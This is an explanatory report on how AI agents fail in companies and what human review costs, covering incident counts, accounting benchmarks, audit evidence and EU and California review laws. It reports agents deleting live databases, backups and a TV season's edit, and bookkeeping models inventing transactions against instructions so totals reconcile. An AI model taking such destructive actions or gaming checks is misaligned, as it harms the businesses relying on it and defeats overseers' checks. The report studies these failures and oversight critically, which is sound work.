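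The value of backups also depends on whether the data can be recreated by other means. PocketOS could rebuild some bookings from payment records, but a finished film edit has no comparable records. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

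Human approval might have stopped the PocketOS deletion but, as with refunds, only if the request had given the approver enough information. The agent's command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, not by a name such as "live customer database". An engineer who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, describes the same weakness in approvals of security patches, where the approver "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

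Software also has to enforce the approval requirement, which it did not do in Lemkin's case. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, but users can configure which actions it may take. After the December incident, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems. It tightened its rules on changes to its shopping site after further outages in 2026.

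Reviewing every command would be as slow as reviewing every refund. If only five of an agent's 1,000 daily commands delete something, checking those at two minutes each takes ten minutes, but they can be hard to recognise. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion inside a general-purpose web request, which a filter looking only for familiar file-deletion commands would have missed. Confirmation is therefore safer when the company that stores the data requires it, because its system can identify which requests delete something, however they arrive.

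These cases offer little evidence that review alone makes an agent safe. At PocketOS and Replit, a limit on access or a way to undo the deletion would have prevented lasting data loss even if nobody had been paying attention. Review is more useful where software cannot easily distinguish harmful actions from helpful ones, as with the incorrect advice at Meta, but only if the reviewer has enough time and knowledge to find the error.

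### How researchers count incidents

The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event under one number. Incident 1152 has five reports on Replit, including The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The database's *Railway API* page, on the software that received the PocketOS command, lists three reports under incident 1469. Members of the public can submit reports, so an incident number doesn't mean that an investigator confirmed the event. The wording is often cautious. For example, the database's *Incident 1471*, on Meta, describes what the agent "reportedly" did and "allegedly" caused.

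The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries, which it says do not represent its official views. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. Another, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although The Information described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. Such errors matter more to someone adding up the entries by type of harm than to someone looking for examples, who can read the original reports.

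The most detailed count of agent incidents at companies comes from Cyera, a data-security company. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from both collections, the security press, AI-safety research and online discussions. They cleaned and grouped the records with prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed them manually. They considered 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system damaged a company's live systems without any attacker.

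Halamish and Tokarev's breakdown of the incidents is harder to follow. They list 59 incidents of poor access control, 22 of data exposure and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but they do not explain this. They also give 18 data-loss incidents in one place and 22 data exposures in another. In the text, they attribute 65 of the 137 damage cases to deletion and 19 to financial harm, but the chart shows 69 and 10. Deletion is the largest group in both, but the discrepancies make the exact figures hard to trust.

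Some of the examples also stretch the definition. In one, a user's coding agent wrongly moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between the user's own trading accounts, which is hardly a company incident. In another, a chatbot at Sears Home Services exposed 3.7 million customer records, which the article attributes to a publicly accessible database. An employee could have made the same mistake with a database of telephone helpline records. The article also repeats the 13-hour Amazon interruption without including Amazon's reply, and the PocketOS deletion without mentioning the recovery a month before the article.

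Combining collections can also introduce duplicates. PocketOS appears as one incident with three reports in the AI Incident Database, and again in the OECD's monitor, so these two sources alone could add two to four records to the raw data. Halamish and Tokarev grouped their records to address this but do not estimate how often the grouping failed. Missed duplicates inflate the count, while merging separate incidents, such as two database deletions by the same tool, reduces it.

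### Why a count is not a failure rate

Of the 7,246 reports collected, 188 (2.6%) met Cyera's criteria. This share is not the rate at which agents cause damage. Calculating that rate would require the total number of tasks that agents carried out, including those that went well, and no public database records them.

The number of reported incidents is roughly

reported incidents = tasks × failure rate × share of failures that become public.

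Only the number of failures that became public is known, and only approximately. That number would be 188 if agents carried out one million tasks, 1.88% of them caused damage and 1% of those failures became public. It would also be 188 if agents carried out one billion tasks, one in 100,000 caused damage and 1.88% of those failures became public. The failure rate in the first example is 1,880 times the rate in the second.

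The same problem makes trends in incident reports hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a sharp rise, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. This is plausible, but the number of agents in use may have risen just as sharply. For example, if monthly reports rose from five to 20 while the number of agents rose from 50,000 to 400,000, the rate per agent would halve. People may also have become more likely to report deletions once such stories attracted attention.

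Publicity can make people blame AI agents for failures they did not cause. In November 2026, many people online blamed agents for problems at airlines, banks and Microsoft. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking and reported more ordinary causes for most of the outages. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traced the company's outage to a hidden defect in Windows that heavy traffic exposed. The outage tracker Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports in one week, the most in a year, although there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

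AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of these outages. Forlini reports that Senator Mark Warner's office linked the banking problems and one at the National Security Agency to badly installed patches, at a time when companies were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug. Researchers could reasonably count every outage with some connection to AI, including those linked to the patches, or only wrong actions by agents, but the two totals would not be comparable.

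Errors that are hard to notice are probably much rarer in the collections than in practice. A deleted database stops work and is newsworthy, while a wrong figure in an invoice may go unnoticed for months. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their data favours dramatic public cases and that they have almost certainly undercounted failures that leave no trace. The large share of deletions therefore doesn't show that deletion is the most common error, or the one a company should spend most of its review time on.

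Cyera also has an interest in the conclusions, because it sells data-security products and recommends that companies apply such controls to agents. Halamish and Tokarev write that their recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but they did not test this. They point out that almost all the deletions involved a coding agent with no confirmation step. That alone is little evidence of how well confirmation works, because if 95% of coding agents run without it, about 95% of the deletions would involve such agents even if confirmation made no difference. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to compare failure rates with and without confirmation on similar tasks, including cases where a person approved the deletion anyway.

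## Errors in accounts and professional reports, and what auditors ask for

Incident databases mostly miss errors such as wrong figures in accounts. Companies rely on internal checks to find these errors, and auditors test whether the checks work. AI models still make many mistakes in bookkeeping tests, but no company appears to have publicly blamed an AI agent for a failure of its financial controls.

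### Internal control, material weakness and audit trail

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of checks that gives a company reasonable assurance that its published accounts are right. A common example is the three-way match, in which an employee or a program compares an invoice with the order and the delivery record before the company pays it. If the invoice is for 100 chairs but only 80 arrived, the company holds the payment. Another common check is separation of duties, which means that whoever adds a new supplier cannot also approve payments to it.

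A material weakness is a gap in these controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error (roughly, one large enough to matter to investors) will get into the accounts and not be caught in time. A company whose agent can both add suppliers and pay them might have a material weakness even if every payment so far was correct. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) found that 238 of 3,307 annual reports (7%) by companies registered with the US securities regulator disclosed at least one material weakness. Nearly all of the 238 involved missing documentation, policies or procedures, and 58% involved software, security or access.

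An audit trail is the record that lets someone trace a figure in the accounts to the documents and approvals behind it. For the chairs, it would include the order, the delivery record, the invoice and the name of the person who approved the payment. If an agent did the matching, the trail should also show which documents the agent read, what it did and which version of the model it used.

### Why auditors cannot test an agent like ordinary software

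Fixed-rule software is easy to test. If a matching program blocks one invoice for a wrong quantity, it will block every such invoice until someone changes the program. An auditor can therefore test each rule once or a few times, then check who can change the program and whether someone approved each change.

Because an agent may treat the same invoice differently on another run, the auditor has to test a sample, just as they would for a check done by people. An agent that gets 11% of matches wrong would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 25. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 matches with no mistakes, assuming the sample resembles the company's other invoices. If the agent fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, a sample with just two such invoices would probably miss the problem.

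The sample also loses much of its value when the vendor updates the model. If the vendor releases a new version in July, 300 correct matches from the spring are poor evidence that its matches in the autumn will be correct.

Using a second agent to approve the first one's work may not restore the separation of duties. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that when agents share a model, a single flaw can affect all of them. Two employees are less likely to share all the same misunderstandings.

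### Deloitte Australia's partial refund

The best-documented AI errors in a professional report involved an AI drafting tool, not an autonomous agent. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments for not meeting their obligations. Deloitte completed the report in July 2025.

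On 22 August a journalist told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that a welfare academic had found serious errors in a Deloitte report. Five days later, the department sent Deloitte a second query from the journalist, about citations of court cases. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

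Deloitte acknowledged in September that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors. The firm had used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but wrote that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors.

On 8 September the department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. It also required Deloitte to review and correct the documents, and to supply a statement for publication explaining the corrections and how the firm had verified its references. Deloitte also had to correct a letter that had implied to the finance department that the client already knew the cause. CFO Dive later reported that a spokesperson had confirmed a refund by Deloitte of over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value of A$440,000.

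Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. In its covering letter, Deloitte said that the methodology now disclosed the code-analysis tool, but did not mention any disclosure of the AI use that had probably caused the errors. In an October apology letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

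The case is therefore better evidence of missing review than of failed review. Checking the references would have been cheap. If the report had 150 references and each took five minutes to look up, the work would have taken 12.5 hours and, at A$300 an hour, cost A$3,750, less than 4% of the refund.

### AccountingBench and forced reconciliations

Deloitte's report was public, but a company's ledger usually is not, and an error there can carry over from one month to the next.

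In 2025, the research company Penrose used AccountingBench to test AI models on a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books month by month, recording each month's transactions and checking that the balances agreed with sources such as bank statements. Penrose compared their results with those of a certified public accountant.

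After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). Later in the year, balances were wrong by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before correctly interpreting the source data and did not correct the resulting mistakes, which carried into later entries.

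The books still passed the monthly checks. Suppose the ledger shows $50,000 in cash but the bank statement shows $48,800. An accountant would look for the missing $1,200, which might be an unrecorded bank charge. A model can instead invent a $1,200 expense, and the totals will agree. Penrose's write-up, quoted by readers in a discussion on frontpage, describes models inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, although their instructions explicitly forbade this. Human bookkeepers sometimes force a match too, with what accountants call a plug entry.

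The scores are a poor guide to current performance, because the models are more than a year old and the test covered only one company. But the forced matches show that comparing totals cannot distinguish a real expense from an invented one, and better models do not remove that weakness. A company should also require a supporting document for each entry, and a person or software has to confirm that the document is genuine and relevant.

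### Accounting tests with 2026 models

Newer models still struggle with realistic month-end work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. The models had to find the relevant files themselves, about seven or eight per task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model.

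These figures probably overstate how often agents would fail at ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers selected tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. To complete a task, a model also had to meet every criterion, and there were about 14 per task on average. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 49% of tasks with 14 criteria.

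When the researchers examined 74 poor attempts by the three best models, they found that most of the failures involved faulty reasoning and none involved tool use. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In a sample task about a law firm, Muse Spark 1.1 saw that two records both showed a zero balance and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment. It missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees recorded in the wrong account. The totals agreed, as they did in AccountingBench, but here the model had not invented any entries.

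The top score on the test's current leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is 71.5%. The leaderboard covers 100 tasks instead of 160, so the change in tasks may explain part of the increase. Mercor sells training data to AI developers, which gives it a reason to publish tests that leave room for improvement.

Scores are much higher when the task is short and the request contains the figures needed. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) includes questions such as how to record one month of a $12,000 annual insurance premium. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 91.1% of the benchmark's 101 tasks, and 86.1% in all three runs. A response can pass with a score of 0.8, so some of the passes may contain errors. DualEntry sells accounting software, but it graded the answers with fixed rules, which leaves less room for favouritism.

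Neither test carries one month's mistakes into the next, so it is unclear whether a 2026 model's accounts would still drift as far over a year as those in AccountingBench did.

Fixed rules may still be better than an agent at finding errors of a known kind. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) planted errors in the tax records of invented Brazilian companies. They priced each missed error at the expected fine and each false alarm at R$250 of wasted work. With clean scans of the documents, the best agent's mistakes cost an average of R$5,699 per company, compared with R$108 for a strong set of rules. With the worst scans, the gap was smaller, with averages of R$5,986 for the agent and R$4,937 for the rules.

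Fixed rules can also fail completely when something unexpected changes. In a later part of the study, delivery stamps had a date format that the rules could not read, so the rules missed all 15 of the affected errors, while the agent found them all. A sensible compromise is to have a model transcribe the documents and let fixed rules check the result. This cost less than adding an agent's own findings to the rules in 54 of 60 companies, and more in none. Auditors can also test the rules in the usual way and need to sample only the transcription. The study is exploratory, partly because one of its validity checks failed.

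### Evidence that auditors want

KPMG's guidance on agents consists largely of questions for managers to answer before deploying one, including where people approve the agent's work, who is accountable for important judgements and how the agent passes on exceptions. An auditor will want evidence that the review took place and that the reviewer could have found an error. A log entry reading "approved, 14:02" is weak evidence if the reviewer saw only a total.

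Adding a human reviewer may not satisfy an auditor. In KPMG's study of material weaknesses, the most common problem in preparing the accounts was that managers' reviews lacked precision, timeliness or adequate oversight. A company that relies on such a review to control its agent may therefore be adding one weak control to another.

KPMG also asks whether the company logs the agent's key actions and whether anyone reviews the logs. It warns against shared accounts. If three agents and two employees all use the login "finance-admin", the log may show a payment but not who or what made it. Giving each agent its own login solves this at little cost and lets the company limit what each agent can do.

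Accounting firms differ somewhat on what the evidence should cover. EisnerAmper advises companies to treat AI output as an assertion that somebody must validate. EY wants evidence of how the AI shaped a judgement, in addition to a check of the final output. For a three-way match, checking the output is usually enough, since an auditor can repeat the comparison. But when a company publishes an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, the outcome isn't known yet, so the auditor needs to know which data and assumptions went into the estimate.

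KPMG asks who can create or modify an agent and how the company reviews new models before using them. It recommends testing agents against results known to be correct. For example, a company could keep 300 past invoices with verified outcomes and rerun the agent on them after every update. This is harder when the agent is part of purchased accounting software, because the vendor may change it without telling customers. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), a US body that represents audit firms, warns of "invisible AI" in everyday accounting systems, which can influence a company's accounts without the company knowing.

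Vendors often offer a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect its customers' accounts. KPMG cautions that a standard report may not cover the risks of agents, and advises customers to check whether its control objectives address AI explicitly. These reports also rely on customers operating certain controls themselves, and KPMG expects those controls to depend increasingly on people. A company that buys an agent to reduce checking may therefore still need its employees to do some. AI certifications are even less useful for this purpose, because they generally don't address the specific points in a process where errors could enter the accounts.

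The most authoritative framework comes from COSO, a group of US accounting and finance associations whose 2013 principles many companies use to assess their controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies those principles to AI and adds minimum expectations for controls. It covers uses including reconciliation and autonomous task execution, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. COSO is not a regulator, but EisnerAmper expects auditors to refer increasingly to its guidance.

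The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, amended its standards on auditors' use of technology, but CalCPA, California's association of accountants, notes that the amendments do not specifically cover AI. They also concern the auditors' own analysis, not agents that a client uses to prepare its accounts. Auditors therefore have to assess those agents mostly under general rules on internal control, which make no exception for a missing check because the software was new.

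### No known material weakness blamed on an agent

As of early December 2026, no news report appears to have attributed a material weakness, a restatement (a correction of accounts already published) or an audit finding to an AI agent, though journalists could have missed such a case in a company filing. AI companies can also have material weaknesses for other reasons. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, acknowledged material weaknesses on 4 December and warned that it would delay a filing. *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026) lists "conflicts of interest" as a keyword but has no keywords about AI.

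Because no case is known, agents probably haven't yet caused a series of widely reported accounting failures, but this is much weaker evidence that their bookkeeping is accurate. No company quoted in KPMG's study blames an agent, but the study covers financial years ending no later than June 2025, when fewer companies used agents in accounting. Companies also tend to describe the missing control rather than the tool that made the mistake. If an agent posted wrong entries and nobody checked them, the filing might mention only an inadequate review of journal entries.

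Many errors are also too small to matter to investors. If the online shop's agent overpays 2% of 100,000 refunds by £80 each, the shop loses £160,000, which a company with annual profits of £50 million might not consider material. It would have to disclose a weakness only if the same gap could reasonably let through a much larger error. Private companies generally do not have to publish such weaknesses.

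Restatements by US companies fell by 18% in 2025, according to *Financial restatements drop 18%* (Hood, 2026). The number had already been falling for years, so this doesn't show that AI made accounts more reliable. The drop also doesn't rule out new errors, because a company may take years to discover that it needs to restate.

*84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports on a survey in which 26% of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. The question was about AI in general, so the answers do not show how many of the errors came from agents or affected the accounts.

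## Legal requirements for human review and official estimates of their cost

Auditors look for evidence that somebody reviewed an agent's work, but they mostly let the company decide how much review is needed. For some decisions about people, the law sets a minimum. It may require a person to review every decision, to review a decision when someone affected asks, or only to be able to step in and stop the system. At three minutes per decision, reviewing all of 100,000 decisions a year takes 5,000 hours, while reviewing only the 2% that people contest takes 100 hours.

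The EU's AI Act mostly requires that humans be able to intervene. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions if they request it. A California law, SB 1120, requires that a clinician make the decision whenever a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

### The EU AI Act and the ability to intervene

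The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit assessment, and Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, unlike one that handles retail refunds.

Companies do not have to follow these rules yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The same two dates apply to the specific duties of deployers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

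The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits well enough to notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system safely.

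Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them in it. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, for Annex III systems, tell people when it is helping to make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Otherwise, deployers may organise their own staff as they choose.

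Neither article requires a person to check every decision. A lender could probably comply with a small trained team that monitors the agent's refusal rate, investigates unusual cases and has the authority to reverse the agent's decisions. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to police, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

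### Article 22 of the GDPR and review on request

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual example is software refusing an online loan application. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

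A company that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Article 22 sets no deadline for the review, but the GDPR's general rule gives companies one month to respond to such requests.

The article does not describe the reviewer, so the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, drafted guidelines in 2017 that did. Under the draft, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything added by the person affected by the decision, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

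A company can also stay outside Article 22 by having a person take part in every decision, since the decisions are then not solely automated. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, stresses in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that this participation must be active and "not just a symbolic gesture". An employee who clicks "accept" on every recommendation would not meet this standard. The company can therefore either have people genuinely review every decision, or automate decisions under one of the exceptions and have people genuinely review those that are contested.

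The cost of human review depends heavily on whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object. The Working Party read it as a prohibition, so a company without an exception must involve a person in every case, even if nobody complains. Critics of its draft guidelines had taken Article 22 to be a simple right to opt out, which would require a person only for those who objected (IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*).

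The dispute returned in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. Early in 2026 a draft from the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions (Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The original Article 22 is still in force.

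### California's SB 1120 and review of each refusal

Health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. SB 1120, which California enacted in 2024, lets them use AI for this but forbids the software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), also requires the clinician to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

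For care that has not yet taken place, the insurer must normally decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health. A refusal sent to the patient's doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it. The state can impose a penalty for each missed deadline or other failure.

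The law is less clear about whether approvals also need a clinician. One part reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, which could include a decision that the treatment is necessary. Other parts let the insurer's ordinary staff approve requests and reserve only denials and modifications to clinicians. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the broad wording without settling the question. The reading that only denials and modifications need a clinician seems more natural, because the sentence on determinations refers back to the rule on denials and modifications.

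Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year and would approve 85% of them, and each review takes a clinician ten minutes. Reviewing only the other 15,000 requests would take 2,500 hours, while reviewing the approvals too would take almost 16,700. The ban on delay adds a further difficulty, because software that holds a doubtful request for a clinician may slow the patient's care. The insurer would be wise to have a clinician see these requests well before the deadline.

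### How the cost grows with the number of decisions

Suppose a lender's agent decides 100,000 loan applications a year. If a person spends three minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 5,000 hours a year, which is the work of about three full-time employees. At €30 an hour, the reviews cost €150,000 a year, and this cost rises in proportion to the number of applications.

Review on request also grows with the number of decisions, but it covers far fewer of them. If the agent refuses 10% of applicants and a fifth of those ask for a review, the lender has to review 2% of its decisions, or 2,000. At three minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours and cost €3,000. But three minutes is probably too little for a thorough assessment that includes new information from the applicant. At 30 minutes each, the reviews take 1,000 hours and cost €30,000, a fifth of the cost of checking every decision.

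The ability to intervene has a fixed cost, because somebody has to be available whether the agent makes ten decisions that day or 1,000. One person on duty eight hours a day, 250 days a year, works 2,000 hours, which costs €60,000. The table compares the annual hours of work.

| Form of review | 10,000 decisions | 100,000 decisions | 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, 3 minutes each | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
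| 2% on request, 3 minutes each | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2% on request, 30 minutes each | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One person ready to intervene in office hours | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 or more |

If the lender made fewer than 40,000 decisions a year, checking every application would take less staff time than having someone watch the agent full-time. If the agent also worked at night and at weekends, constant supervision would take 8,760 hours a year, more than checking all 100,000 applications. The AI Act does not explicitly require constant supervision, so a small deployer would probably rely on automatic alerts and an employee with other work. A large deployer benefits much more than a small one from a duty to be able to intervene, at least until there are too many alerts for one person to handle.

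### The European Commission's estimate

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the time users of high-risk systems would spend on human oversight would cost roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on how they used the system.

At €30 an hour, this would pay for about 170 to 270 hours. The lender could spend three minutes on each of 3,300 to 5,300 applications, or 3% to 5% of the total. That would cover three-minute reviews of the 2% of decisions that applicants contest, but not 30-minute reviews. It would also cover only about a tenth of the cost of a full-time monitor. The estimate is plausible for a company that uses a high-risk system occasionally or adds oversight to an existing employee's duties. It is far too low for a company that chooses to review every case at this scale, though the final Act rarely requires that.

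### California's estimate and the objections to it

California has published a more detailed estimate for a different set of rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed letting people opt out when a business uses automated technology for a significant decision about them, such as one on housing, lending or employment. A business could refuse this opt-out if it let people appeal to a qualified human decision-maker. Businesses would also have to notify people before using the technology and explain its role on request.

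Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that each business would spend $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year to comply. They assumed that compliance would take about a quarter of a year, with four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours. They valued this time at a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour.

The economists did not know how many businesses would use the technology in ways the rules covered, so they calculated the total cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law. The average of the three totals was $835 million. Using this average amounts to assuming that about 58% of the businesses would have to comply, but the assessment offers no direct evidence for that share. The estimated hours are also uncertain, because they rest on the economists' judgement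 and on experts' comments about other parts of the package.

For later years, they assumed that the cost would fall to between 15% and 30% of the first year's, or about $125 million to $250 million. That is roughly $4,100 to $8,200 per business, enough to pay for 45 to 90 hours of a developer's time. This resembles the European Commission's range and has the same limitation. The calculation multiplies the number of businesses by a fixed number of hours, so a lender that hears 2,000 appeals is assigned the same cost as one that hears none. The result mainly reflects the cost of setting up notices and request systems, and is a poor guide to the cost of human review.

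The California Department of Finance (2024) examined the assessment in September 2024. It generally accepted the method and did not question the hours or the hourly rate. Its criticisms concerned the forecasts for the wider economy. For example, it asked why the rules would eventually raise investment in the state by nearly 36%, and which industries would lose jobs before employment recovered.

Two months later, a report that business interests commissioned from the consultancy CMC (2024) called the estimates "seriously understated", partly because they counted too few businesses. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) says the report also faulted the assessment for underestimating the pay of employees and outside auditors. Both corrections could raise the total considerably. For instance, if twice as many businesses had to comply at a rate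 50% higher, the $835 million would become $2.5 billion. But neither correction would make the cost depend on the number of appeals. CMC came closer to this problem when it pointed out that the estimate left out the effects of how consumers and businesses would respond to the rules.

In May 2025 the agency cut back the proposal. It expected the changes to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the cost of the earlier draft, according to the National Law Review (2025). This saving covers the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so reducing the $835 million by 64% would not give a reliable figure for automated decisions. The final package took effect on 1 January 2026, with later deadlines for some duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025).

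The California Privacy Protection Agency explained in its replies to comments that the revised rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Some commenters still found this too broad. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, had argued instead that the rules should also cover systems that assist people's decisions. EPIC's concern is reasonable because, as under Article 22, a business can avoid the rules by leaving the decision to a person. If a regulator accepts a very superficial check as a human decision, the business can escape the duties at little cost.

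### Arguments for and against mandatory review

The best argument for mandatory review is that it gives people redress. Suppose a lender's agent refuses an applicant because of a debt the applicant has already repaid. Running the agent again on the same records will probably produce the same refusal, but a person can read a bank letter confirming the repayment and overturn the decision. Senator Becker made a similar case for SB 1120 in health care, arguing that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand" a patient's history and needs (Office of Senator Becker). This argument is strongest when the affected person has information that the system lacks, and it supports review on request as much as review of every case.

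Mandatory review can also make a specific person accountable. The lender is generally responsible for its agent's decisions, but a customer may struggle to find anyone who can explain or change them. SB 1120 addresses this problem by requiring a named clinician and a direct telephone number. However, the company may blame the named reviewer for errors that the reviewer had no time to find.

Review is less convincing as a remedy for bias. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) warned that AI can reinforce human bias and hide it behind apparent neutrality. In EBF's *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017), European banks answered a similar concern by saying that human decisions are often biased too and that automation can make decisions fairer. Either may be true of a particular system, but a reviewer who sees one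 loan application at a time cannot tell that the agent refuses one group twice as often as another with the same finances. The lender would have to compare results across many applications. SB 1120 sensibly requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically as well as have clinicians decide individual cases.

The main argument against reviewing every decision is the cost, which would be €150,000 a year for the lender in the example. Applicants would also wait longer, even when the agent was right. California's assessment cannot show whether such spending is worthwhile, because it puts a monetary value on reductions in cybercrime but not on the benefits of the rules for automated decisions.

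Firms may also comply with a mandate in name only. A manager who must get through 100,000 reviews has a reason to reward speed over care. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires experiments, but a regulator can at least ask how often they change a decision. If the lender's reviewers changed none of 100,000 decisions, either the agent was almost perfect or the reviews were a formality. Planting a few known errors among the applications would help show which was true.

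Requiring review only of refusals avoids much of the cost. If the agent refuses 10% of applicants, checking those decisions for three minutes each takes 500 hours instead of 5,000. It also protects people who would not have known how to ask for a review. However, it misses loans that the agent should have refused. The lender has a financial reason to look for those, but they may also harm borrowers who cannot afford the repayments.

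## What companies report about the cost of human review

Few companies publish what they spend on checking an agent's work. The official estimates assume a fixed number of hours per business. Companies' accounts could replace that assumption with real figures, but they rarely list review separately. Public sources contain other facts, such as the share of orders that people handled or the size of an outage that led to a new rule. Knowing what makes up the cost of review helps in estimating it from these facts.

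### Five parts of the cost

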